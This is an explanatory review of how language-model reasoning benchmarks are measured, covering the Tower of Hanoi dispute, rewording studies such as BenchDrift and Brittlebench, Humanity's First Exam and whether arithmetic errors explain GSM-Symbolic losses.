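To move N disks, one has to move the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then put the smaller ones back on top. If M(N) is the number of moves, then M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so two take 3, three take 7, and N take 2^N − 1.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, focuses on this length. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. The last two columns of the next table show how often a model would get the whole list right if it got each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time, assuming errors are independent.

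| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A full answer for 15 disks is about five times as long as the 64,000-token limit, so no model could have given one. Lawsen adds that models sometimes stop on purpose. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The checking program would mark that answer as a failure to solve the puzzle.

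Lawsen objects that models received zeros on River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. The boat in Apple's larger puzzles held three people, and with a boat that size the puzzle cannot be solved for six or more pairs.

Lawsen also criticized Blocks World. Apple's prompt asked for the shortest list of moves, but the program accepted any list that worked. The shortest list is much harder to find, so a model that followed the instructions would have taken on a harder task than the program required. The prompt in Apple's revised paper asks only for "the sequence of moves".

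Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says that budget constraints allowed too few trials for strong statistical conclusions.

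### What each side conceded

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They say they dropped the River Crossing puzzles because larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later study of the same two puzzles, describes the dropped cases as mathematically unsolvable and counts them as a critical limitation of the design.

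Lawsen had to correct the token calculation. An earlier version assumed that a model would rewrite the growing list of moves at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse was observed. Readers pointed out that models usually go straight to the final list, in which case the tokens would be enough for about 12 disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and now argues that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have left.

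The revised explanation doesn't fit the errors well. If models were just cutting their answers short, the moves they did write should be correct. Yet in attempts at the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50.

Longer lists of moves made a perfect answer less likely, but ordinary slips don't seem to explain all of these failures. The models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, which suggests that they got at least 99.3% of moves right. If that rate held, most first errors in an 8-disk list would come after move 50. They came earlier, so the models were probably less reliable on each move when the puzzle was larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves with 10.

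In a test by Shojaee and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most likely next token and still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9. This rules out bad luck in the choice of tokens, but not the demand of writing a long list, since a model that always picks the most likely token can still make a mistake about where a disk is.

Their experiment with the algorithm gives stronger evidence on Hanoi than on Checker Jumping, because the Hanoi instructions determine every move. The algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping was a search procedure that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. A model following it still had to search, so its failure shows less about whether it could carry out a known solution.

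Lawsen's Lua test removes the long list, but it may also remove most of the reasoning, because Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could have memorised the function. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point about letting models use software tools, which they compare to a student wanting a computer to do the integrals in a calculus exam. Using 15 disks doesn't make Lawsen's task harder, since the same function works for any number of disks.

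River Crossing with three pairs is the hardest case for Lawsen's argument to explain. It has a solution of only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by move 4, and neither the token limit nor the impossible puzzles can explain that. The wording of the rule about actors and agents may have been a separate obstacle, as "how many more" was for Hudson's children. Shojaee and colleagues reproduce a chain of thought from Claude that describes the rule as unclear and then raises a concern about a violation that hasn't happened. Repeating the test with a plainer version of the rule would help to show whether the wording was an obstacle.

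The two sides might disagree about Hanoi even with perfect data. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out a long series of logical steps as part of reasoning. Lawsen regards it as mechanical once the model knows the method, and asks whether tests can tell "reasoning from typing". The same disagreement arises over whether arithmetic is part of mathematical reasoning. All the models in the Hanoi dispute date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the dispute is a poor guide to how well current models can solve the puzzle.

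### Removing one demand at a time

Every test demands something besides reasoning, so a defender can always find another demand to blame for a failure. If the token limit doesn't explain it, perhaps the wording does, or the notation. This is a weakness of the view, because a view that can excuse every possible failure doesn't explain any of them.

To test this view, researchers have to name the demand in advance, remove only that demand, and check whether accuracy returns. Multiplying the success rates gives a numerical prediction. The imaginary model that scored 86% had a 90% success rate at calculating. If someone did its calculations for it, its score should rise to about 95%, because 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95. If the score stayed at 86%, arithmetic was not the problem.

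It is difficult to remove one demand from a test without changing anything else. The "won't get" question removed a confusing phrase but also suggested a method, and Lawsen's Lua prompt removed the long list of moves but also encouraged the model to recall a solution. A fairer Hanoi test would be to give a model a position from the middle of a 10-disk solution and ask for only the next move. The answer would be a few tokens long, but the model would still have to work out which disk to move. Consistently correct answers would support Lawsen's view, and frequent mistakes would support Apple's.

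Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come close to this standard in *WMIP*, a study of how well 18 models keep track of changing numbers. In one item, Leo has 15 points, James has 18 and Carol has 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, and Leo then loses 2 and later 3, so he ends with 12. Under the standard prompt, the models had to give only the final number, in at most 16 tokens. They got 31.7% right on items with three to seven changes and 84.9% on separate items with a single change, so most of them could do the individual sums.

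Hou and colleagues then gave the models the same items but told them to write out their steps and put the answer on the last line. Accuracy rose to 88.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 of 60 items correct to all 60. The new prompt also came with a 512-token limit, so they tested that limit with the old instructions and found that it explained less of the gain than the new instructions did. The test didn't completely isolate one demand, since the instructions about steps and about the last line changed together.

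Taking the 31.7% as a measure of whether models understand gains and losses would be badly wrong for most of them. But Hou and colleagues wanted to measure tracking without written steps, so for them the low score is a valid result. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) goes further and classes limited working memory as a fundamental reasoning failure. On that definition, letting a model write things down helps it get around a failure of reasoning.

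The explanation does not fully account for the failures of the three smallest models in the study. With written steps, they solved only 19 to 21 of the 60 items, while the other 15 models solved at least 54, so having to keep the totals in mind can't have been their only problem. Difficulty with arithmetic is a plausible further cause for one of them, Falcon3-1B, which solved just 13 of the 90 single-change items. It is less plausible for the other two, which solved nearly two-thirds of those items. Confirming it for any of the three would require a separate test.

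## The view that inconsistency across wordings is itself the finding

Finding out why a model failed can take a separate test for each possible cause, and many people who rely on a model have no use for the answer. A shop's website chatbot will get the same question in hundreds of wordings. Knowing that the model chose the right operations but multiplied incorrectly doesn't help a customer who receives the wrong total.

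A standard benchmark poses each problem in the one wording its writers happened to choose, but users word problems in their own ways. On this view, a test should pose each problem in many wordings and report how often a model succeeds across all of them.

Nobody can answer this argument by tracing the failures to arithmetic, because it makes no claim about reasoning. Its supporters do have to decide which wordings to include and how to combine the results, and both decisions can change the score a great deal. There are three obvious ways to combine them:

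- Average accuracy over all the wordings tells a user what to expect when asking once.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share of problems that a model solves in every wording. It matters most when a single failure is costly, for instance when software runs the same task thousands of times.
- Best-case accuracy is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one wording. It hints at what the model might be able to do under better conditions.

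### Rewording the four-books problem

In a GSM8K problem about four books on a shelf, the first book is 31 mm thick and the second is 50 mm. The third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first. The total is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm, and Microsoft's model Phi-4 gets it right.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, use this problem to introduce BenchDrift, an IBM program that rewords benchmark problems and records which answers change. It makes four kinds of change:

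| Kind of change | What it alters | Version of the four-books problem | Phi-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Wording and style | Begins "Would you be so kind as to calculate" | 188 mm |
| Referential | How the text names things | Calls the second book "the next book" | 188 mm |
| Pragmatic | Tone and context | Puts the shelf in an artist's studio | 188 mm |
| Structural | Organisation | Breaks the question into several smaller ones | Not enough information |

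One language model writes the variants. Another discards any variant that would lead a new reader to a different answer, so "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes" but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days". The model under test then answers the original and the remaining variants, and another language model marks its answers.

Thakur and colleagues call a change in either direction drift. Positive drift is the share of all problems that a model fails in the original wording but solves in at least one variant. Negative drift is the share that it solves in the original wording but fails in at least one variant. It follows that:

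Best = reported score + positive drift

Worst = reported score − negative drift

They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics problems). Each problem had between 3 and 92 variants, with an average of about 20. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording. Its positive drift was 5.8 points and its negative drift was 55.2, so its best-case score was 99.2% and its worst-case score was 38.2%.

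The table shows the GSM8K results in per cent. The last column is negative drift divided by the reported score.

| Model | Worst | Reported | Best | Share of right answers lost in at least one variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 60 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 87.6 | 98.2 | 68 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2 | 86.2 | 98.2 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 82.6 | 97.4 | 77 |
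| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 48.0 | 88.8 | 91 |
| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4 | 48.0 | 88.6 | 97 |

### How wide a range to expect

Almost any model will have a wide range if the test includes enough wordings. If a model has an independent 97% chance of answering each of 20 variants correctly, it will get all 20 right only 0.97^20 ≈ 54% of the time. A model with only a 10% chance on each variant will get at least one right 1 − 0.90^20 ≈ 88% of the time.

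Phi-4's results are close to what this kind of calculation predicts. Of the 33 GSM8K problems it failed in the original wording, it solved 29 (88%) in at least one variant. Of the problems it solved in the original wording, it also solved 41% in every variant. With 20 variants, a success rate of 95.6% on each would produce that figure. That rate is higher than Phi-4's reported score.

The worst-case score depends heavily on the number of variants. GSM8K problems had fewer than MMLU questions, and Thakur and colleagues say elsewhere that their drift rates are based on roughly 13 variants per problem. If Phi-4 had an independent 93.4% chance of answering the original and each of 13 variants correctly, it would get all 14 right 0.934^14 ≈ 38% of the time, almost the same as its worst-case score of 38.2%. The fall from 93.4% to 38.2% is therefore compatible with no drop in average accuracy. An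 average over the variants would show whether accuracy dropped, but the main results give only the worst, reported and best scores.

Best-case scores are even less informative for multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed at random among four options, separately for each of 20 variants, would be right at least once 99.7% of the time. The eight models' best-case scores on MMLU, which ranged from 90% to 97%, are therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

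The calculation shows only that a small chance of failure on each wording is enough to produce a range of 61 points. It doesn't show that the models were answering at random. Thakur and colleagues had them always pick the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

Comparing kinds of rewording gives better evidence that wording matters, because it relies less on all-or-nothing scoring. Pooled over all benchmarks, the models lost 48.9% of their right answers when a question was broken into smaller ones, but only 11.7% when whitespace was added. The most damaging changes were also largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Neither pattern would appear if every rewording carried the same small risk of a wrong answer.

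Thakur and colleagues also checked two other explanations. The first was that rewording only breaks answers the model was unsure of. Confident answers did hold up better, but rewording still broke 18.5% of the answers given with the highest confidence. The second was that rewording changes a problem's difficulty, which they estimated by length. Rewordings of about the same length broke 19.6% of right answers, compared with 28.9% for shorter versions and 34.7% for those more than twice as long. The result for shorter versions suggests that extra reading isn't the whole explanation. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a short problem can be harder than a long one. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, found only a modest correlation (0.28) between a problem's length and how often five models failed it.

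### Do the best models depend most on wording?

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the models with the highest scores have scores that depend most on the wording. Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, negative drift minus positive drift rose almost linearly with the reported score (r = 0.98, slope = 1.08).

But a model that scores 93% has 93 points to lose and only 7 to gain. Suppose rewording flips the same share s of every model's right and wrong answers, and let R be the reported score. Then:

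Negative drift − positive drift = sR − s(1 − R) = s(2R − 1)

This is a straight line with a slope of 2s. If s is about one half for every model, the slope is about 1, close to the observed slope. The pattern would therefore appear even if all the models were equally sensitive to wording.

The last column of the table, however, shows that a stronger model's right answers are more likely to stay right when questions are reworded. On GSM8K, the two strongest models failed at least one rewording of about 60% of the questions they had answered correctly, while the three weakest failed at least one rewording of over 90%. Strong models still lose more points because they start with more right answers.

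### When the variant is wrong

All of this assumes that the variants still have the same answer, but no human checked them. Thakur and colleagues call this the most important open question for trusting their exact numbers.

Their own example shows why. The printed part of the structural variant asks how much thinner the third book is than the second, how thick the third book is, and what the total thickness is, but gives no measurements. If the full variant left them out too, Phi-4 was right to answer that it didn't have enough information.

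Another example is a problem about buying four apples at $3 each and two oranges at $5. One variant supplies the whole formula for the total and asks for the result, and Qwen3-8B still got it wrong, so the error can't be a failure to choose the operations. Qwen3-8B's 48% on GSM8K is also strange, because the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.6%. The test setup may have lowered its score, for example by limiting the length of answers.

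Thakur and colleagues repeated the study using other models to write the variants, check them and mark the answers. The ranking of models by fragility barely changed, but average negative drift fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. This drop of up to 11.9 points is larger than the confidence intervals for individual results, which extend at most 4.4 points either way, although Thakur and colleagues describe it as within them. Most of the drop appeared when the original model still wrote the variants and only the models doing the checking and marking were replaced. Roughly a fifth of the measured negative drift may therefore depend on which language model did the checking and marking.

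Thomas and Thomas (2026) found in *FormInv* that such variants can change the meaning of the original. They had GPT-4o reword mathematical theorems and asked nine models whether each statement was true. When people examined 15 rewordings that had changed a connecting phrase such as "if", they found that 7 had changed the meaning. A typical mistake was to turn "if" into "if and only if". For example, if a number divides both m and n, it divides m + n, but the reverse is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. A model that correctly rejected the new statement was marked wrong under the answer key.

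To find such mistakes with little effort, Thomas and Thomas look for rewordings that most models get wrong after getting the original right. They tried this on MathCheck, an existing benchmark, using four models. The method flagged 4 bad rewordings in 129 groups of problems. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because its answers had matched the faulty key.

With this method, a real weakness that most models share would look just like a faulty rewording. BenchDrift has the same ambiguity. Thakur and colleagues take the agreement between models as a sign that some kinds of rewording are hard for all of them, but the models would also agree if breaking a question into smaller ones often removed information.

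### Known theorems in new words

Thomas and Thomas also tested how much of their result was arithmetic. In their main experiment, nine models judged 50 true theorems in about seven wordings each, including the original. DeepSeek V3 judged 96.4% of all statements correctly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 86.0% correctly. The gap was much larger when a theorem counted only if the model got every wording right, with DeepSeek V3 at 82% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 50%.

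They then randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across all the statements and rescored the models. This kept each model's accuracy but broke any connection between its answers about the same theorem. The gap between the most and least consistent models was 40.3 points with the shuffled answers and 32.0 points in the real data, so the differences in ordinary accuracy were more than enough to explain the gap in consistency.

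The real answers were about 9 points more consistent than the shuffled ones, so a model that failed one wording of a theorem was more likely than chance would predict to fail another. A worst-case score alone can't distinguish a model that is weak on a few topics from one that makes occasional mistakes on every topic. The difference matters to users because they can avoid topics where a model is weak.

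For a fairer comparison, Thomas and Thomas looked only at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one of the six rewordings wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. Small failure rates still compound across six rewordings, although Thomas and Thomas argue that restricting the set removes this problem. The restriction does remove differences in which theorems the models know. If the failures were independent, the two figures would correspond to failure rates of about 1% and 9% on each rewording, which is still a large difference between two models that both knew the theorems.

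The failures were also repeatable. Thomas and Thomas asked Haiku each question eight times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. For 35.4% of the theorems it knew, Haiku got at least one rewording wrong at least three-quarters of the time. Counting less regular failures raised the figure only to 37.5%. Someone who used one of the wordings that Haiku regularly got wrong would probably not have got the right answer by asking again.

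### Easy questions, sixteen times

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, applies all-or-nothing scoring to much newer models. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It has 544 elementary questions, some with images, in 136 families of four (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

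Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly in each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in a row. The questions in a family share the same logic but may differ in their wording, objects or layout, so families are a looser test than rewording alone.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all five solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough. When they had to get everything right, they passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families, with an average of 85.8%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

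OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, passing 97.8% of single attempts and 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only 0.978^16 ≈ 70% of families, so the errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families. It was almost perfectly reliable on most of these questions, and its failures were of particular kinds.

Many of those kinds involve seeing. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the test's 544 questions, or 58% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). More time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. Someone who wants to know whether models can reason could ignore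 most of these errors, but they matter to someone who needs a model to read signs.

The scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four attempts. They also wanted failures that people would find absurd. A random sample of easy questions would almost certainly give higher scores.

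It is also unclear how well people would do under the same rule. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though every starting question had been answered correctly by at least three of four raters. If their errors were independent, raters with that average would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People would probably do better than that, because their errors cluster too, but a family score of 85.8% might still match or exceed the human level.

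### Does sensitivity fade in stronger models?

Developers might hope that the problem will disappear as models improve. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. The study compared 34 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of nearly every question. On average, models gave more than one answer across the original and its paraphrases for 15% to 30% of the questions.

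Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent (r = 0.79). More accurate smaller models tended to be less consistent (r = −0.51), because some of the weakest chose the same wrong answer every time. Consistency is therefore not a strength by itself, since a model that always chose option 1 would be perfectly consistent.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Brittlebench*. They changed the questions in several established benchmarks, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos or extra context, and compared Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with open models. The table shows how many percentage points a model lost under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

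| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Changes to words, such as joining them, splitting them or deleting common ones, hurt the commercial models about as much as the open ones. These changes might also slow a human reader down. Three annotators checked samples of the changes most likely to affect the meaning, and a language model checked samples of all of them. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the question kept all the information needed to answer it. This is a stronger check than BenchDrift's, although it doesn't show that the altered questions were as easy to read as the originals.

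GPT-5's results may not represent it well, because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out a chain of thought raised its accuracy but made it only slightly less sensitive to wording. Its average loss under three of the most damaging changes to words fell from 2.79 points to 2.38.

Paraphrasing barely changed most of these models' accuracy, while BenchDrift reports huge ranges, because the two studies count different things. Suppose a model gets 94 of 100 questions right in the original wording and 94 in a paraphrase, but misses a different six each time. Romanou and colleagues would record no change in accuracy, while Thakur and colleagues would record six points of negative drift and six of positive. If the model missed a few different questions in each of 20 paraphrases, its worst-case score could fall below 50% while its average stayed at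 94%.

Paraphrasing may also make some questions easier. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases and suggest it may have standardised the language or produced text that is easy for other models to process. Models would not get this help with questions written by human users.

Thomas and Thomas's results fall between the two positions. More accurate models tended to change fewer of their right answers (a rank correlation of −0.57), but reasoning models still changed some. DeepSeek R1 gave a wrong answer to at least one rewording of 18.4% of the theorems it otherwise got right, about twice the rate of GPT-4o. Sensitivity to wording seems to decline as models improve, but unevenly, and two models with similar scores can still differ in how often rewording changes their answers. Most of these studies cover models that newer ones have since overtaken. Humanity's First Exam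 is the exception, and the best model it tested still failed about one family in 13.

### Rankings and absolute scores

People may expect too much of a benchmark when they read its score as a success rate. Even if rewording lowers every model's score, the models' ranking may stay the same, and that ranking may be all someone needs to choose between them.

The best evidence for this comes from image recognition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that thousands of papers used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. A CIFAR-10 score doesn't measure the ability to recognise objects in general, but popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on the larger ImageNet, and rankings on ImageNet carry over well to many other sets of images.

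One topic of the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's 2024 talk, *The emerging science of benchmarks*, was the "external validity of model rankings", meaning whether rankings hold outside the original test. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied how they drove progress despite their flaws.

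Lunardi and colleagues found much the same pattern in language models. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals, and only one scored higher. But the model rankings on the two versions had a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, which means that at most about one pair of models in 20 changed order.

Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This is compatible with Lunardi and colleagues' finding, although it sounds like the opposite. Average scores in Lunardi and colleagues' study ran from 24%, roughly what guessing would give, to 87%, so most pairs of models were too far apart for paraphrasing to reverse their order. Romanou and colleagues compared six models with much closer baseline scores and counted any change in their order. The rank correlations in their study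 were still between 0.63 and 0.96, depending on the change and on whether the prompt included solved examples.

Rankings are therefore least reliable among the leading models, which people most want to compare and whose scores are often only a point or two apart. Which model does better can also depend on the kind of rewording. In Thomas and Thomas's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the rewordings that reversed a comparison, such as writing 0 ≤ √x for √x ≥ 0, while GPT-4o failed none. When the rewording replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10.0% and Sonnet 6.0%. Some kinds of rewording were tested on only about two dozen statements, so the percentages are uncertain.

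A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Humanity's First Exam by either measure, but the measures have different uses. Someone who asks a single question of this kind and can check the answer may be happy with 97.8%. A company that wants to automate such a task without supervision would need to know which families Astra kept making mistakes in, and whether its own task resembles them.

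## How much of the lost accuracy is arithmetic

Anyone judging a model's reasoning needs to know why it got an answer wrong. In one GSM8K problem, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages, for a total of 82. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (Gangwar, Bhat and Kani, 2025) includes the answer of a small model that wrote 6 + 38 = 42 for the fish sausages and 38 + 42 = 74 for the total. The model chose both operations correctly but got both sums wrong.

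What the losses on GSM-Symbolic show about reasoning depends on how many of them come from errors like these.

### Setting up a problem and working it out

Cheng and colleagues measured the two skills separately in Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. They presented each GSM8K test problem in the four forms described earlier for Weng's pay: the full problem, the bare calculation, the expression with numbers and the expression with letters. In the main comparison, the models had to answer without a chain of thought.

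The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite each problem with letters in place of numbers and supply a formula. They then put the original numbers back into the formula, checked that it gave the known answer, and corrected the failures by hand. GPT-4o-mini also marked the formulas from the models being tested, and it agreed with human markers on 94% of a sample of 120. In one case it wrongly accepted 12y when the right formula was (12/x) × y.

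On GSM8K, the models made fewer errors when writing expressions than when calculating. Cheng and colleagues then let four of the models write out their steps, and the table shows how many percentage points each gained.

| Task | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Bare calculation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
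| Expression with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Writing out the steps raised Qwen2.5 32B's score on the bare calculations by 58.2 points. Since no score can exceed 100%, without written steps the model solved at most 41.8% of these calculations, but it correctly wrote 76.8% of the formulas that used letters instead of numbers. For Llama-3 8B, the figures are at most 35.2% and 45.7%. Writing out the steps therefore helped these models mainly with arithmetic and somewhat with planning.

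Accuracy on the formulas doesn't measure planning alone. When it wrote out its steps, Llama-3 8B solved at least 64.8% of the full problems but got only 56.7% of the formulas with letters right. Either it remembered some of the answers, which Cheng and colleagues consider possible, or writing a whole solution as one formula adds difficulty.

On SVAMP, a set of word problems that each need one operation, even the smallest models calculated well, often better than they wrote expressions. The models had trouble on GSM8K because they had to do several operations in a row without writing anything down.

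This limits what the study can explain about GSM-Symbolic, where models did write out their steps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that drops in accuracy on altered problems may come mainly from arithmetic errors, but they didn't test altered problems.

They also looked for the two skills inside Llama-3 8B, using problems with one operation and numbers up to 50. The choice of operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers at layers 15 and 16, and the first signs of the result at layer 18. They then copied the model's internal state from a problem with the answer x − y into a run on a problem that required 5 + 3. When they did this at the middle layers, the model ranked 2 above 8. The copied state contained no numbers, so it must have carried the instruction to subtract. Planning and calculating therefore seem to be separate stages in this model, at least for the simplest problems.

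### Were the new numbers harder?

Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted GSM-Symbolic to test logic, so they tried to keep its numbers close to those in GSM8K. They had to widen the ranges somewhat to get 50 valid versions of each problem. In an appendix, they report that the new problems have more three-digit answers and fewer shorter ones, but conclude that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly".

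Ivanova and colleagues questioned this in their post for ICLR Blogposts. They examined the template that Apple's paper uses as its illustration. In the original problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the total is 62, so there are 14 balls. The template uses totals between 100 and 500 and requires between 85 and 200 balls, so it can't produce the original problem.

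The larger numbers' effect on accuracy was estimated by measuring how often two models correctly added numbers of different lengths, then multiplying the estimated success rates for the three operations in the toy problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the result was 0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 82.1% with Apple's number ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

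One template is weak evidence about all hundred, so Długosz and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare all the integers in the original questions with all those in the new ones. For every possible cut-off, the test compares the share of each set that lies at or below it, and it reports the largest gap. That gap was 12 percentage points (D = 0.12, p < 0.001), and the new questions had the larger numbers.

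Apple counted digits in the final and intermediate answers, while Długosz and colleagues counted digits in the question text. Both found an upward shift, but they disagree about whether it was large enough to matter, which depends on how well each model calculates.

### A measure of digit load

Długosz and colleagues needed a single number for the size of the integers in a problem. They took the base-10 logarithm of each integer n written in digits and added the results:

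γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

For Weng's 12 dollars and 50 minutes, γ = 1.08 + 1.70 ≈ 2.8. If the numbers were 1,240 and 3,500, γ would be 3.09 + 3.54 ≈ 6.6. Multiplying either number by ten adds 1 to γ. Długosz and colleagues chose logarithms because longer numbers may take more tokens and large numbers are probably rarer in training data.

The measure is crude, as they acknowledge. It leaves out fractions, decimals and words such as "twice". It also doesn't account for the operation, so 12 + 50 has the same load as 12 × 50, and a sum with no carrying can have the same load as one with carrying in every column.

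### Eight significant drops

With this measure, Długosz and colleagues reran the main GSM-Symbolic test on 20 of the 25 models. They left out the four OpenAI models, largely because of cost, and one Microsoft model that they couldn't get to run.

They analysed the answers with a mixed model, a kind of regression that gives each template its own baseline. Suppose an AI model nearly always solves the toy problem and nearly always fails one about phone calls. Fifty versions of each give 100 answers, but those answers mostly just show again that the AI model can solve the first problem and not the second. The regression allows for this by estimating how hard each template is. It also estimates how much the odds of a right answer change when a new version replaces the original, using a single figure for all templates.

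To test how much the result depended on Apple's choice of templates, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the regression. They did this 2,000 times for each model. They counted a drop as significant if fewer than 2.5% of the usable refits showed a rise instead.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. With 20 tests at this threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, counting both rises and drops. After a correction for the number of tests, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2 remained significant.

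Długosz and colleagues then added digit load to the regression. The table shows the eight models' scores in per cent. It also shows the factor by which a new version multiplied the odds of a right answer, before and after this adjustment. A factor of 1 means no change.

| Model | Originals | New versions | Factor | Factor after adjusting for load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
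| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

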